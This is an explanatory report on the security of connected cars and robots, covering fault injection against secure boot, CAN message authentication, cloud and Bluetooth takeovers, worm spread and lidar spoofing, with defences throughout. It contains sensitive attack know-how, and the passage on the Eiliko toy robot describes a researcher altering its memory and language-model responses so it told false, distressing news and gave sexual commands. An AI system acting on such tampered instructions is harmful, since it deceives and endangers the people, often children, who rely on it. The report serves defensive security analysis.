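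Most disturbances have no effect or just crash the chip. A thief with a few minutes would probably fail, but an owner can restart the machine and keep trying for weeks. Suppose one disturbance in 1,000 defeats a check and each attempt takes 5 seconds. An attacker would then succeed after about 1.4 hours on average. If the chip performs the check twice, at moments the attacker can't predict, and the chances are independent, only one attempt in a million succeeds and the average rises to 58 days. The real gain may be smaller, because one disturbance could affect both checks. Chips can also contain sensors that detect an abnormal voltage and stop the start-up. Medam and Bruce note that such measures must be affordable in mass-produced ECUs, so makers concentrate on defending against attacks that people could repeat on many vehicles.

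Faults can also disturb running software, such as the fail-safe routine of a drone's autopilot, after every start-up check has passed. An owner may not need a fault if they can replace an ECU with one that has no signature check.

### The 2023 research on Tesla's infotainment computer

Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*, used fault injection on the infotainment computer that runs a Tesla's central display. Tesla's cars did not check software signatures in 2014, but by 2023 they had a full chain of trust, which the researchers called a good example for others.

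The attack gave them full control over the software on this computer, and they used it to switch on heated rear seats that Tesla sold as a paid extra. They also extracted the credentials the car uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers, and personal data such as contacts and places visited.

They gained control over only some of the car's paid features. A separate processor, the gateway, stores the list of features and accepts changes to protected entries only with a valid signature. The researchers could unlock the seat heaters because the test car's older firmware did not yet protect that entry. Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* reported that the method might also unlock Full Self-Driving, but that the researchers had not tested this. Werling and colleagues said that changing a protected entry would require another flaw, in the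 gateway itself. Their demonstration did not involve steering or braking.

The altered software also did not survive a restart, so the researchers had to repeat the fault each time the infotainment computer started. The changed seat setting did remain. Tesla told them it was relieved that a single fault did not give permanent control.

Tesla could not repair the underlying weakness with an update because the fault affects the first check, which the chip performs before it loads any software that Tesla can replace. Researchers had found two earlier flaws in the same family of chips. The first, found in 2019, was in a program that the chip loads from ordinary memory, and firmware updates repaired it. The second, found in 2020, was in the chip's read-only program, so the manufacturer could correct it only in newly produced chips. Fixing the chip's susceptibility to physical disturbance also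 requires a change of hardware.

Software can still limit what an attacker gains. Tesla told the researchers that its 2022.44 release had made the rear seat heaters a protected entry, so the trick they had demonstrated no longer works on cars with newer gateway firmware. But at the end of 2023, in Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat*, the same team showed that this kind of attack also worked on the computer that runs Tesla's driver assistance, not just on the infotainment computer. One reason they attacked it was that the protection also kept crash investigators from the car's camera recordings.

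Yang (2023), in *Tesla Jailbreak Unlocks Features via Firmware Patching and Voltage Glitching*, thought the research could create a market for unofficial unlocking but called the task exceptionally complex. A finished device could spare customers that work, as finished products did for owners of diesel pickups. Having to repeat the fault at every start makes such a device less convenient but does not rule it out.

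### Genuine software and false messages

Even a brake controller with genuine firmware can act on a false speed reading, because CAN messages carry no proof of who sent them.

The usual remedy is a message authentication code. The sender and receiver share a secret key, which the sender uses to compute a short code from each message. The receiver repeats the computation and discards the message if the codes differ. Someone without the key can't compute the right code for a new message.

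An attacker could still record a genuine message and resend it later, since its authentication code remains correct. *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* (2026) therefore requires the receiver to reject any message it has already accepted. The usual method is to include a freshness counter when computing the code and increase it with every message.

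A message on the classic CAN bus carries only 64 bits of data, so space is short. The *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* from AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that writes software standards, defines a profile with a 24-bit code and 8 bits for the counter, which together take up half of the message. Both ends store the full counter, but the sender transmits only its last 8 bits. The receiver then takes the smallest number that ends in those 8 bits and is greater than the last value it accepted.

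Suppose the last accepted counter is 1,000, whose last 8 bits equal 232. If an attacker resends that message, the receiver looks for the next number above 1,000 with the same last 8 bits, which is 1,256. It computes the code for 1,256, which doesn't match the recorded code for 1,000, so it rejects the message.

A forger without the key can still guess a 24-bit code, with a 1 in 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) chance of being right each time. At 1,000 guesses per second, success takes about 4.7 hours on average. If the receiver checks only one guess per second, the average rises to 194 days. But an attacker might exploit this limit by sending wrong codes until the receiver also ignores genuine messages.

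The harm from a lucky guess depends on the message. One false speed reading may have little effect, because the real sender keeps transmitting the true speed many times a second, but a single forged command to unlock the doors could be enough for a thief.

When each message carries 8 bits of the counter, the receiver can miss up to 255 messages in a row and still reconstruct the full value. At 100 messages per second, that is a gap of about two and a half seconds. After a longer gap the two ends must synchronise again, and until then the receiver may reject genuine messages. *Extending AUTOSAR's Counter-based Solution for Freshness of Authenticated Messages in Vehicles* proposes a profile that synchronises faster. The 2026 design for CAN FD, a newer version of the bus with longer messages, transmits 16 bits of the counter and so tolerates 65,535 lost messages in a row.

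The counter must also keep its value when the car is switched off, or old recordings would become valid again. Saving it after every message would wear out the memory, so this design saves an upper limit about once every 1,024 messages. After a restart, the counter continues from that limit, which skips some numbers but never repeats one.

Authentication codes do not protect against a corrupted ECU that has the key. Several ECUs often share one key so that they can all read the same message. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) explains that any of them can then send a message in another's name, and the receivers can't tell which one sent it. MACsec and CANsec, two newer methods for protecting messages in vehicles, have the same problem. Owners who extract a key from an ECU can also send messages in another ECU's name, which is another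 reason to keep keys inside an HSM.

The codes also can't stop an attacker from blocking messages. Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road*, reviewed 150 papers on CAN security. Of the 107 that contributed to defences, 88 focused mainly on protecting messages against falsification and only 5 on protecting the ability to communicate. They found several effective defences against falsification and concluded that CAN is easier to secure than its reputation suggests. They also found that three newer kinds of in-vehicle bus share most of CAN's underlying weaknesses, so replacing the bus alone would not solve the problem.

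### Reports to the maker's servers

Remote attestation lets the maker look for altered software from a distance. During start-up, the device records the hash of each program before running it. A server then sends the device a random number, and the device signs this number and the recorded hashes with its own key. The server compares the hashes with those of approved software. The random number prevents the device from reusing a report made before its software was altered.

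Uptane includes a simpler version of such a report. Each ECU signs a statement listing its installed software, the time, any attack it has detected, and a number that changes with every update cycle. The Director compares these statements with its inventory of the car's ECUs. If an ECU is missing or its signature does not match the recorded key, the Director should refuse the update request. A legitimate repair can look like an attack because a replacement ECU has a different key, so Uptane recommends that authorised mechanics report such changes to the maker.

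If ordinary software writes the report, altered software can give the hash of the approved version. *zk-ScalHard* therefore proposes basing the report on protected hardware. But this fails if an attacker extracts the signing key. According to Uptane, anyone who has an ECU's key can send false reports. In the Tesla research, the attackers obtained the car's own server credentials, which suggests that an owner with enough skill could realistically extract a signing key.

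An accurate report can also omit the change that matters. In the Tesla case, the infotainment computer would have run genuine software again after a restart, so a list of software hashes would have looked normal even though the altered seat setting remained.

The maker can also detect tampering by comparing its activation logs, which record the features it has enabled on each car, with the features the car reports using. A car that uses FSD without a recorded activation has probably been tampered with, even if all its software is genuine. The maker can then block the feature remotely, as Tesla apparently did in South Korea. This check depends on accurate usage data, so an owner who copies the signals of an activated feature but suppresses that data may escape notice.

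A machine that stays offline sends no reports, but this doesn't prove tampering, because cars also lose contact in underground garages or remote areas. Uptane allows for some vehicles being offline for long periods. A maker could issue permissions that expire after, say, 30 days without contact, so that an offline car loses its optional features. Honest owners without a mobile network would lose them too, and an owner who had altered the software that checks the date could avoid the deadline. Applying this method to anything the car needs to drive safely would also be dangerous.

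### Signatures that have to last 15 years or more

Medam and Bruce put the expected service life of vehicles at 10 to 20 years, so a car sold in 2026 may still be on the road in the 2040s. By then, powerful quantum computers or advances in mathematics may let attackers work out a private key from the public key, at least for the signature methods common today. They could then sign software that every car with that public key would accept, without stealing the private key or opening a car.

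The US standards agency NIST has approved signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers. One of them, ML-DSA, produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve method. A central computer can easily run ML-DSA, but a small ECU may lack the memory or take too long to start. Medam and Bruce therefore want makers to build in spare capacity now.

The boot ROM is the hardest part to change. If it can check only an old type of signature, an update can add a newer type to the later stages, but an attacker who can forge the old type can still replace the bootloader and everything that loads after it. During the transition, requiring both an old and a new signature is safer than relying on either alone, but if the machine accepts either one, an attacker needs to forge only the weaker.

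The security company Autocrypt already sells a certificate system for vehicles that supports ML-DSA, according to a press release, *Autocrypt Announces Release of Post-Quantum PKI Product for Automotive OEMs* (The Quantum Insider, 2025). The company says carmakers can adopt it without overhauling their existing infrastructure. That may be true of the servers that issue certificates, but the system can't rewrite the boot ROM of cars already sold. Quantum computers threaten the codes on the CAN bus much less than they threaten signatures, because the codes rely on shared secret keys.

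When a car has gone years without an update, Uptane requires it to work through every list of valid keys it has missed. Each list must carry signatures made with keys from the previous one. If attackers have learned to forge those signatures in the meantime, they can offer the car a false list, and the maker will have to replace the keys by hand in a workshop.

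## How outsiders take over vehicles and robots through wireless links and cloud accounts

Signature checks keep altered programs out of a machine, but genuine software may still accept commands from a stranger. In many published remote takeovers of cars and robots, the attackers found a Bluetooth service, web page or cloud server that didn't properly check who was sending commands, so they didn't have to forge a signature or open the machine.

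### From a wireless link to the motors

A remote attacker first needs an interface they can reach, such as the machine's Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or mobile connection, or the maker's cloud. They then look for a missing check. Authentication establishes who sent a request, for example through a password or digital certificate, and authorisation establishes whether that sender is allowed to make it. If a server authenticates every customer but never checks which car belongs to whom, any customer can unlock any car.

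A missing check or a programming error can give the attacker a foothold, meaning control of one computer in the machine. In a car, this is often the infotainment computer or the unit that handles the mobile connection. Neither controls the steering or brakes, so an attacker who wants to affect the car's movement still has to reach the ECUs that do, or send them messages they will accept.

Carmakers use network separation to prevent this last step. They put the connected computers and the driving ECUs on different networks, linked only by a gateway that forwards messages on an approved list. For instance, the gateway might pass the car's speed to the display but discard a brake command from the display. An intruder in the infotainment computer could still listen through the microphone and track the car's location, but couldn't stop the car.

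The separation can't be complete, because buyers want functions that cross it. Starting the engine from a phone, for example, requires a path from outside the car to the driving ECUs. An intruder can use any command that the gateway lets through, and may be able to get others through by altering the gateway's software. Separation also doesn't stop an intruder in the maker's cloud who sends ordinary commands, since the gateway is meant to forward those. But such an intruder can do only what the maker's remote service offers, which for most cars includes unlocking the doors but not steering.

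### The 2015 Jeep demonstration

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from about ten miles away while a *Wired* journalist drove it on a highway near St. Louis. They switched on the wipers and the music, then disabled the accelerator, so the Jeep slowed with traffic behind it. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes.

The Jeep's infotainment unit had a mobile connection, and one of its services accepted commands over that connection without a password. This gave Miller and Valasek control of the unit's main processor. That processor couldn't send messages on the CAN bus, but a second chip beside it could, and this chip accepted new firmware without checking for a signature. They installed a version that sent the messages they wanted. The Jeep had a barrier between its entertainment and driving functions, but an intruder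 on the entertainment side could replace the firmware that enforced it.

The electronic control units (ECUs) for braking and steering still limited what Miller and Valasek could do. They could disable the brakes only at low speed, because the brake controller rejected the necessary diagnostic command at higher speeds, and they could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

Fiat Chrysler, the maker, recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States and mailed owners a USB stick with corrected software. The mobile operator Sprint also blocked the connection the researchers had used, which protected cars whose owners never installed the update. Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no accident or injury from such an attack.

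### Remote attacks on cars in 2025 and 2026

Many newer cars have stricter gateways and check firmware signatures, but they also have more connections. *From Mechanical Lock-Picking to Autonomous Driving Deception* (Lounis, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicles, concludes that opportunities for attackers are growing rapidly.

Attacks that reach the steering are still possible, though few have been published since 2015. In April 2025 PCA Cyber Security presented an attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf that started over Bluetooth and gave control of the horn, mirrors and steering wheel while the car was moving. The weaknesses it reported included poor filtering of traffic between the car's CAN buses. A barrier inside the car had also failed in the Jeep attack ten years earlier.

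Attacking a carmaker's servers can take much less work. In January 2025 the researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described a flaw in a Subaru website for employees. Anyone could reset an employee's password without proving who they were, then use the account to locate, unlock and start Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan, and see where a car had been over the past year. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of their report. The attack didn't require a weakness in the cars themselves, but it gave no control over steering or brakes, which Subaru's remote service doesn't offer.

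In January 2026, contestants at Pwn2Own Automotive, a hacking competition in Tokyo, demonstrated 76 previously unknown flaws, mostly in infotainment systems and electric car chargers. The competition pays contestants for taking control of a single component, and the successful attack on Tesla's infotainment system went through a USB port. Such components therefore still contain many flaws, but the results don't show that an outsider could cause a crash remotely.

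For most drivers in 2026, theft, tracking and disruption through an account or a server are more realistic remote threats than an attack on steering or brakes. Such an attack usually requires exploiting several flaws in one model, and few criminals would profit from it. That may not deter a state or someone who wants to harm a particular person.

### Robots with missing checks

Robots often have weaker internal barriers than cars, and some have none between the wireless link and the motors.

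The G1 is a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, and the G1 EDU is its version for research and teaching. Before such a robot can join a Wi-Fi network, the owner's phone has to send it the network's password, usually over Bluetooth. The phone and the robot may not share a secret yet, so this first connection is hard to protect. A maker can require the owner to press a button on the robot or enter a code printed on it, which at least keeps out people who can't touch the robot.

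In September 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in this set-up process that gave an attacker full control of four Unitree models, the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Less than a year later, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme found another way into the G1 EDU, which The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes. The robot accepted the first set-up messages from any Bluetooth device nearby. The later steps required a secret key, but Unitree's cloud would give a robot's key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot. Laflamme then used an error in the Wi-Fi set-up software to take full control of the computer it ran on. That computer also runs the robot's movement, so he didn't have to get past a gateway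 to reach it.

Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud in July 2026, before Laflamme published his findings. He said the check stops the attack as he demonstrated it. The route through the cloud now works only for someone who already has the robot's key or whose account is linked to the robot, so the robot's owner can still use it.

Reports differ on how fully the flaws have been fixed. The Hacker News wrote in late August that nobody had confirmed which firmware version fixes them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) calls the problem largely fixed, because Unitree released firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not tested it. Owners have good reason to install it, because Laflamme also found a second flaw that doesn't depend on Unitree's cloud. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-76639*, an entry in a Croatian vulnerability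 database, this flaw affects firmware up to version 1.5.2 and lets an attacker on the robot's local network take full control without logging in.

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot made by the US company Ghost Robotics. It had no login, so anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could watch through its cameras, steer it, change its sensor settings and trigger its emergency stop, according to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A second flaw let an intruder with a modified app join the operator's session unnoticed. A third let an intruder on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

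The third flaw is probably the most dangerous for people near the robot, because they depend on the operator to stop it if something goes wrong. An attacker would first have to get onto the robot's local network, so the flaws don't expose the Vision 60 to the whole internet. INCIBE rated all three flaws as high severity and listed no known exploitation. Its advisory listed no fix, and still listed none by early December, when Modern Robotics & A.I. described it.

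Each Shark robot vacuum, made by the US company SharkNinja, identified itself to the company's servers on Amazon's cloud with a digital certificate. But SharkNinja had not restricted each certificate to the vacuum that carried it, so someone who took a certificate from one vacuum could use it to send commands to others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. A security tester quoted in Rogerson (2026), *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, calls this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The researcher who found the flaw, known as tokay0, used it on his own vacuums to obtain live camera pictures, stored maps of the home and Wi-Fi passwords.

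The case also shows how an owner's physical access can become an outsider's remote access. An attacker needs to open only one shop-bought vacuum to obtain a certificate that works on other people's. An HSM would make the certificate's key harder to copy, but an attacker who controlled that vacuum might still use the key in place, so SharkNinja had to correct the permissions in the cloud. Tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and SharkNinja repaired it on 20 July, at about the time he published his findings. The company told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed" the vulnerability.

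Energize Lab sells Eiliko, a small desktop robot that talks with its owner using a language model. The researcher Sammy Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations and profiles of more than 31,000 children stored on the company's servers, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). He could also change what a robot remembered and how its language model responded. In a test, he made a robot belonging to a journalist from *The Verge* claim that the journalist's parents had died in a car accident. In a later test, the robot gave sexually explicit commands. Some safeguards still worked; the robot advised against getting into a stranger's car.

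Eiliko can't run anyone over, but a child may believe what it says or do what it asks. According to *Ta zabawka może szpiegować wasze dzieci. Słodki robot nie dba o prywatność* (Bliźniuk, 2026), Energize Lab had promised to encrypt voice recordings and delete them immediately after use. The company did not answer Azdoufal or the journalists, who wrote to more than ten of its email addresses and to employees on LinkedIn. It is not publicly known whether the company has since fixed the vulnerability.

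### Why one cloud flaw can affect a whole fleet

A home router normally blocks strangers on the internet from connecting to a robot vacuum. The vacuum therefore opens a connection to the maker's cloud server and keeps it open to receive commands. Every vacuum of that brand does the same and acts on what the server passes on. If the server doesn't check who may command which vacuum, an attacker can send commands to another one just by naming it in the request. Attacking a second vacuum takes hardly more effort than attacking the first, and the attacker can automate the rest.

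Azdoufal had come across such a flaw before he looked at Eiliko. He was trying to steer his own DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller when he found that DJI's servers accepted his credentials for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). DJI fixed the flaw within weeks.

The number of machines in reach is usually much larger than the number a researcher has tested:

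| Machine | Tested on | Machines possibly in reach | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unitree G1 EDU | Two robots in one room, for spread between robots | Unknown; the Bluetooth attack requires being near each robot | Cloud check in July 2026; new firmware in September, not confirmed |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Not public | Robots whose local network the attacker can join | None reported |
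| Shark vacuums | Vacuums the researcher had bought | About 674,000 in one cloud region | In the cloud, 20 July 2026 |
| Energize Lab Eiliko | One journalist's robot | About 68,000 | None known |

Tokay0 watched one region of Amazon's cloud for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. Of those vacuums, 673,816 (44%) responded to a harmless probe of the command function. He did not take them over, and some might have failed to carry out a real command. A certificate from one region also could not be used to exploit the flaw in another. Azdoufal said that an attacker could alter all the Eiliko robots at once, but he demonstrated the change on only one.

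A maker can prevent this kind of attack by tying each certificate or account to particular machines. In case that check fails, the maker can also limit the damage by capping how many machines one account can control. With a cap of ten, an attacker would need more than 67,000 accounts to command the 674,000 vacuums that responded, and creating so many would probably attract attention. The cap only helps if the server enforces it separately from the check that failed. A stronger measure is to have the owner's phone sign each command with a key that the server doesn't have. An intruder on the server could then block commands but not forge them. However, an owner who loses the phone may have to set up the machine again, and the maker can no longer help owners remotely.

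Fixes in the cloud are also faster than fixes to the machines. When SharkNinja corrected the permissions, it protected every vacuum at once and owners didn't have to do anything, whereas new firmware for the G1 protects only the robots that install it.

### What spread from robot to robot would require

An infected robot could in principle attack others without the cloud. According to IEEE RAS, the researchers who made the 2025 Unitree disclosure said that an infected robot could search for other Unitree robots in Bluetooth range and infect them automatically. In 2026, Laflamme tested whether his own attack could spread between robots, but only with two G1 robots in one room.

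An infection can spread further only if other robots with the same flaw are switched on and within radio range. The infected robot must also be able to carry out the whole attack by itself. In Laflamme's demonstration, the attack included getting the next robot's key from Unitree's cloud, so the ownership check that Unitree added in July stops this form of spread too.

The average number of robots that each infected robot goes on to infect is roughly

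R = c × v × s,

where c is the number of robots it meets while infected, v the share of them with the flaw, and s the chance that an attack on a vulnerable robot succeeds. The infection grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1. Suppose a robot in a warehouse meets five others, 60% of them have the flaw and half of the attacks succeed. R is then 5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the infection spreads. If updates reduce the vulnerable share to 30%, R falls to 0.75 and the outbreak ends, although many robots are still vulnerable.

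A robot that stays in one home may never come near another of its kind, so c is close to zero. Warehouses, laboratories and trade fairs are more plausible places for an outbreak, at least until humanoid robots become common on the street. A cloud flaw is the greater danger for robots scattered across many homes, because it doesn't require them to be near each other.

### What counts of disclosed flaws show

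On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Its first analysis covers data up to 16 November, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the main figures:

- Of 1,134 records that the group assessed, 897 (79%) describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, for example through Bluetooth. Only 8 require touching the hardware.
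- Of 255 records specific to robots, 167 (65%) describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network without a login or any action by the user.
- Of the same 255, only 127 (50%) have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software.
- The group judged that 81 of the 255 (32%) could seriously affect people's physical safety.

The figures, like the individual cases, suggest that missing checks on wireless and network interfaces are a common weakness in robots. The share of repaired flaws may be higher than 50%, because makers can fix flaws without announcing it. The judgement about physical safety is the group's own and does not rest on observed attacks. The group also has some stake in the subject. The security company VicOne helped build the database, and its researchers organise the related Robotic Hacking Village, according to CTFtime, a website that lists hacking events. The underlying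 records are public, however, so others can check them.

A count of flaws doesn't measure how often people attack robots, and it gives the same weight to a flaw in a million vacuums as to one in fifty laboratory robots. The count also depends on what researchers examine. A cheap robot that many researchers can afford may have more recorded flaws than an expensive one that is less secure. Flaws in a maker's cloud may never get a public record, and tokay0 said that SharkNinja questioned whether his finding deserved one.

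For the same reason, the 8 records that require touching the hardware don't show that physical tampering is rare. An owner who opens their own robot and replaces its software may not be exploiting anything a researcher would report as a flaw.

### Harms that have occurred

Outsiders have already misused remote access to vehicles and robots, mostly with simple methods. In 2010 a former employee of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's account to log in to the dealer's web system for immobilising the cars of customers who had stopped paying. He disabled more than 100 cars or set off their horns. The system could prevent a car from starting but couldn't stop a moving one, so nobody lost control on the road, but some customers missed work. Thieves regularly steal cars by relaying the radio signal of a keyless fob from inside the owner's house, without taking control of any computer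 in the car.

In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities. They shouted racist insults through the speakers, and in one home they used the vacuum to chase a dog. Ecovacs blamed passwords that customers had reused from other websites. Researchers had separately shown that the code protecting the camera was easy to get around.

In the Eiliko case, Azdoufal could read the private conversations of people who had not agreed to it. It is not known whether anyone with worse intentions found these conversations first. There is no public evidence of criminal use of the Shark flaw.

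Remote control of a moving car's steering or brakes and takeovers of the G1 appear to have happened only in demonstrations. There is no public report of an outsider taking over a robot and injuring someone with it. This lack of reports is fairly good evidence that such attacks have not happened on a large scale, because many simultaneous crashes or injuries would be hard to miss. It is weaker evidence about single cases. Investigators may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction if the robot keeps no reliable record of who sent its commands, and an intruder with full control could delete any record it does keep.

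## False signals aimed at lidar, radar, satellite positioning and motion sensors

An attacker who can't break into a machine's software or cloud account can still change what its sensors measure. Lidar, radar, satellite receivers and motion sensors turn light, radio waves or movement into numbers, and most have no means of checking a signal's source.

Unlike someone attacking a cloud server, an attacker sending false signals usually has to be near the machine, aim at it and overpower the real signal, then repeat this for each machine. Satellite positioning is an exception, because one transmitter can disturb every receiver for many kilometres around. It is also the only one of these sensors that people are known to disrupt on a large scale.

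### How a lidar measures distance

A lidar fires a short laser pulse and times the echo:

distance = (speed of light × delay) / 2

Dividing by two accounts for the light's trip out and back. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from an object 30 metres away. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves the measured point by 1.5 metres. The lidar repeats the measurement in many directions, many times a second, to build a cloud of points.

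A lidar's receiver responds to any light of the right wavelength that arrives while it is waiting for an echo. If an attacker's pulse is stronger than the real echo, the lidar may record that pulse instead. An attacker can use this to add false points or remove real ones.

Adding a fake object requires precise timing. A point's position depends on where the lidar is pointing and how long the pulse takes to return, so the attacker has to know the scan pattern and follow it. Many newer lidars randomly vary the timing of their pulses so that the pattern can't be predicted. Sending the lidar's own pulses back to it is easier, but the fake object can't appear closer to the lidar than the attacker is.

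Removing an object from a lidar's view requires less precision than adding a false one. A rapid stream of false pulses can replace the real echoes from a pedestrian with random distances, so the detection software finds no human shape among the points. Randomizing the lidar's pulse timing doesn't prevent this, because the attacker isn't trying to match the scan. But removal has to last longer. A false wall may make a car brake after appearing for only a few frames, while the attacker has to keep a pedestrian hidden until the car can no longer stop.

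Some lidars therefore send two pulses for each measurement, vary the gap between them, and accept an echo only if it has the same gap. Manufacturers introduced this to keep lidars on different cars from interfering with each other, but it also rejects most false pulses.

### The 2025 tests on a moving vehicle

For years researchers showed lidar spoofing only at close range and low relative speed. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) lists eight earlier studies with physical tests. Five used a stationary lidar. In the other three, the vehicle moved at no more than 5 km/h or drove alongside the attacker at the same speed. The longest range was 15 metres. The main obstacle was aiming, since an error of one degree misses the target by 1.7 metres at 100 metres.

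Sato and colleagues built a roadside device that tracks a lidar automatically. They tested it on a private road against a car driving at up to 60 km/h, starting from about 110 metres away. They tried to hide a pedestrian, who stood 2 metres to the side of the lane for safety. The table gives the share of measurements in which the detection software missed the pedestrian during the attack at 60 km/h.

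| Distance to pedestrian | Lidar without marked pulses: no attack | Same lidar: attack | Lidar with marked pulses: no attack | Same lidar: attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

The attack on the lidar without marked pulses hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was about 20 metres away. A car needs about that distance to brake from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. Speed made little difference to the attacker's success.

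Against the lidar with marked pulses, the attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres. At 20 to 30 metres, however, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack, so the 50% "success rate" there shows no effect. The two lidars also used different detection software, so the table can't show how much protection the marking itself gave.

Stationary tests provide better evidence on that question. Against two lidars with marked pulses, an older removal attack erased at most about 20% of the points in the targeted area, while an improved version erased 96% or more. A third lidar's marking was so simple that the older attack defeated the marking.

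A dense stream of false pulses still sometimes matches by chance, because the receiver has to tolerate small differences in the gap between pulses. If the receiver accepts gaps within a tolerance T and the attacker's pulses are an interval A apart, the chance of a match is roughly T/A, up to a maximum of 1. Reducing the tolerance to a tenth would force the attacker to fire ten times as often to keep the same chance of a match, and a laser that fires faster overheats and loses power. Makers could also use a longer pattern of pulses, but this would put more laser light into people's eyes or reduce the lidar's range.

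In these high-speed tests, the researchers recorded only what the lidar and the detection software registered. They tested a car controlled by driving software at much lower speeds. At 5 km/h it drove into an inflatable car that it had stopped for when it wasn't under attack, and at 15 km/h it stopped for a wall that didn't exist. That vehicle used an older lidar and relied on it to detect obstacles. The researchers also knew the lidar's model and height, and the road was straight and flat. Robotaxi companies may have defences that nobody outside them has tested.

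Adding a second lidar may help less than expected, because makers usually point lidars at different areas to avoid interference, so only one of them covers a given pedestrian. A more promising defence is software that could recognise the distinctive scatter of random points left by the false pulses and slow the vehicle in response.

### Radio interference with a lidar's electronics

Strong radio signals can disturb a lidar, as lasers can. The lidar's internal wiring can act as an unintended antenna, so the signal can add a false voltage to the one that represents the echo. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used such interference on five commercial lidars to produce small distance errors, missing points, false points and a complete shutdown.

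The distance errors, about 10 centimetres, had little effect in simulations, where five detection programs kept more than 92% of their accuracy. The shutdown is more interesting because it exploits a safety function. A lidar monitors its temperature, power supply and motor, and switches itself off when it detects a serious fault, partly because a laser stuck in one position could injure someone's eyes. Interference can imitate such a fault, and the lidar then stays off until someone restarts it, even after the attacker has gone.

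Radio interference needs much less precise aim than a laser, but its range is short. Jin and colleagues could hide a car from at most 5.5 metres away and shut down two lidar models only from 30 and 50 centimetres. When the target vehicle was moving at less than 10 km/h, they hid a car in 87% of frames while driving close behind the target, and in 84% from the roadside within 4 metres. Radio power falls with the square of the distance in open space, so an attacker would need about 100 times the power to get the same effect at 40 metres as at 4.

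Makers can shield the lidar's electronics, filter out frequencies it doesn't use, or carry each signal on a pair of wires and measure only the difference between them, which cancels interference that affects both. These defenses all add cost. Commercial lidars already pass tests for electromagnetic interference, but those tests mainly cover accidental interference, and Jin and colleagues suggest updating them.

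The short range of radio interference doesn't stop an owner, who can touch the sensor. But an owner can disable a lidar by covering or unplugging it, so radio interference is mainly a concern with outsiders.

### Moving the car on its own map

Many machines also use lidar to work out where they are. In a step called scan matching, the software slides and rotates the latest scan until it fits a stored map or earlier scans. The match gives a definite position only if the scan contains features that fix it in every direction. A long, smooth wall lets the software work out the car's distance from the wall but not its position along it. If a single building corner provides that position, the estimate along the wall depends almost entirely on that corner.

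Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, exploited this dependence. Earlier researchers had altered lidar points at random and barely moved the estimated position sideways or forwards, because scan matching still works when part of the surroundings is hidden. Nagata and colleagues concentrated on the features that mattered most to scan matching, and caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three localisation algorithms they tested on a real vehicle. By the figures they cite, an error of 0.29 metres on a local road or 0.74 metres on a highway is enough to put a car on the lane marking.

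Streets with buildings on all sides are hard to attack this way because one device can affect only part of the lidar's view, and the vehicle can still work out its position from the rest. Open areas with a few landmarks in one direction are easier to attack. The operator of an autonomous bus could use the same analysis to find the vulnerable stretches of its route and add landmarks or rely on other sensors there.

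The attack assumes a vehicle that follows a known route and works out its position from lidar alone. Many self-driving cars also use a motion sensor (IMU), wheel sensors and satellite positioning. A sudden sideways shift of 4 metres in the estimated position would conflict with IMU readings that showed no sideways acceleration, so the result applies more to simple delivery robots and shuttles than to a car that combines its sensor data well.

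### Radar

Car radars mostly measure distance with a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily, known as a chirp. While the echo is on its way, the radar's own frequency continues to rise, so the returning echo is slightly lower than the signal the radar is sending at that moment. The difference gives the distance:

distance = (speed of light × frequency difference) / (2 × rate of rise)

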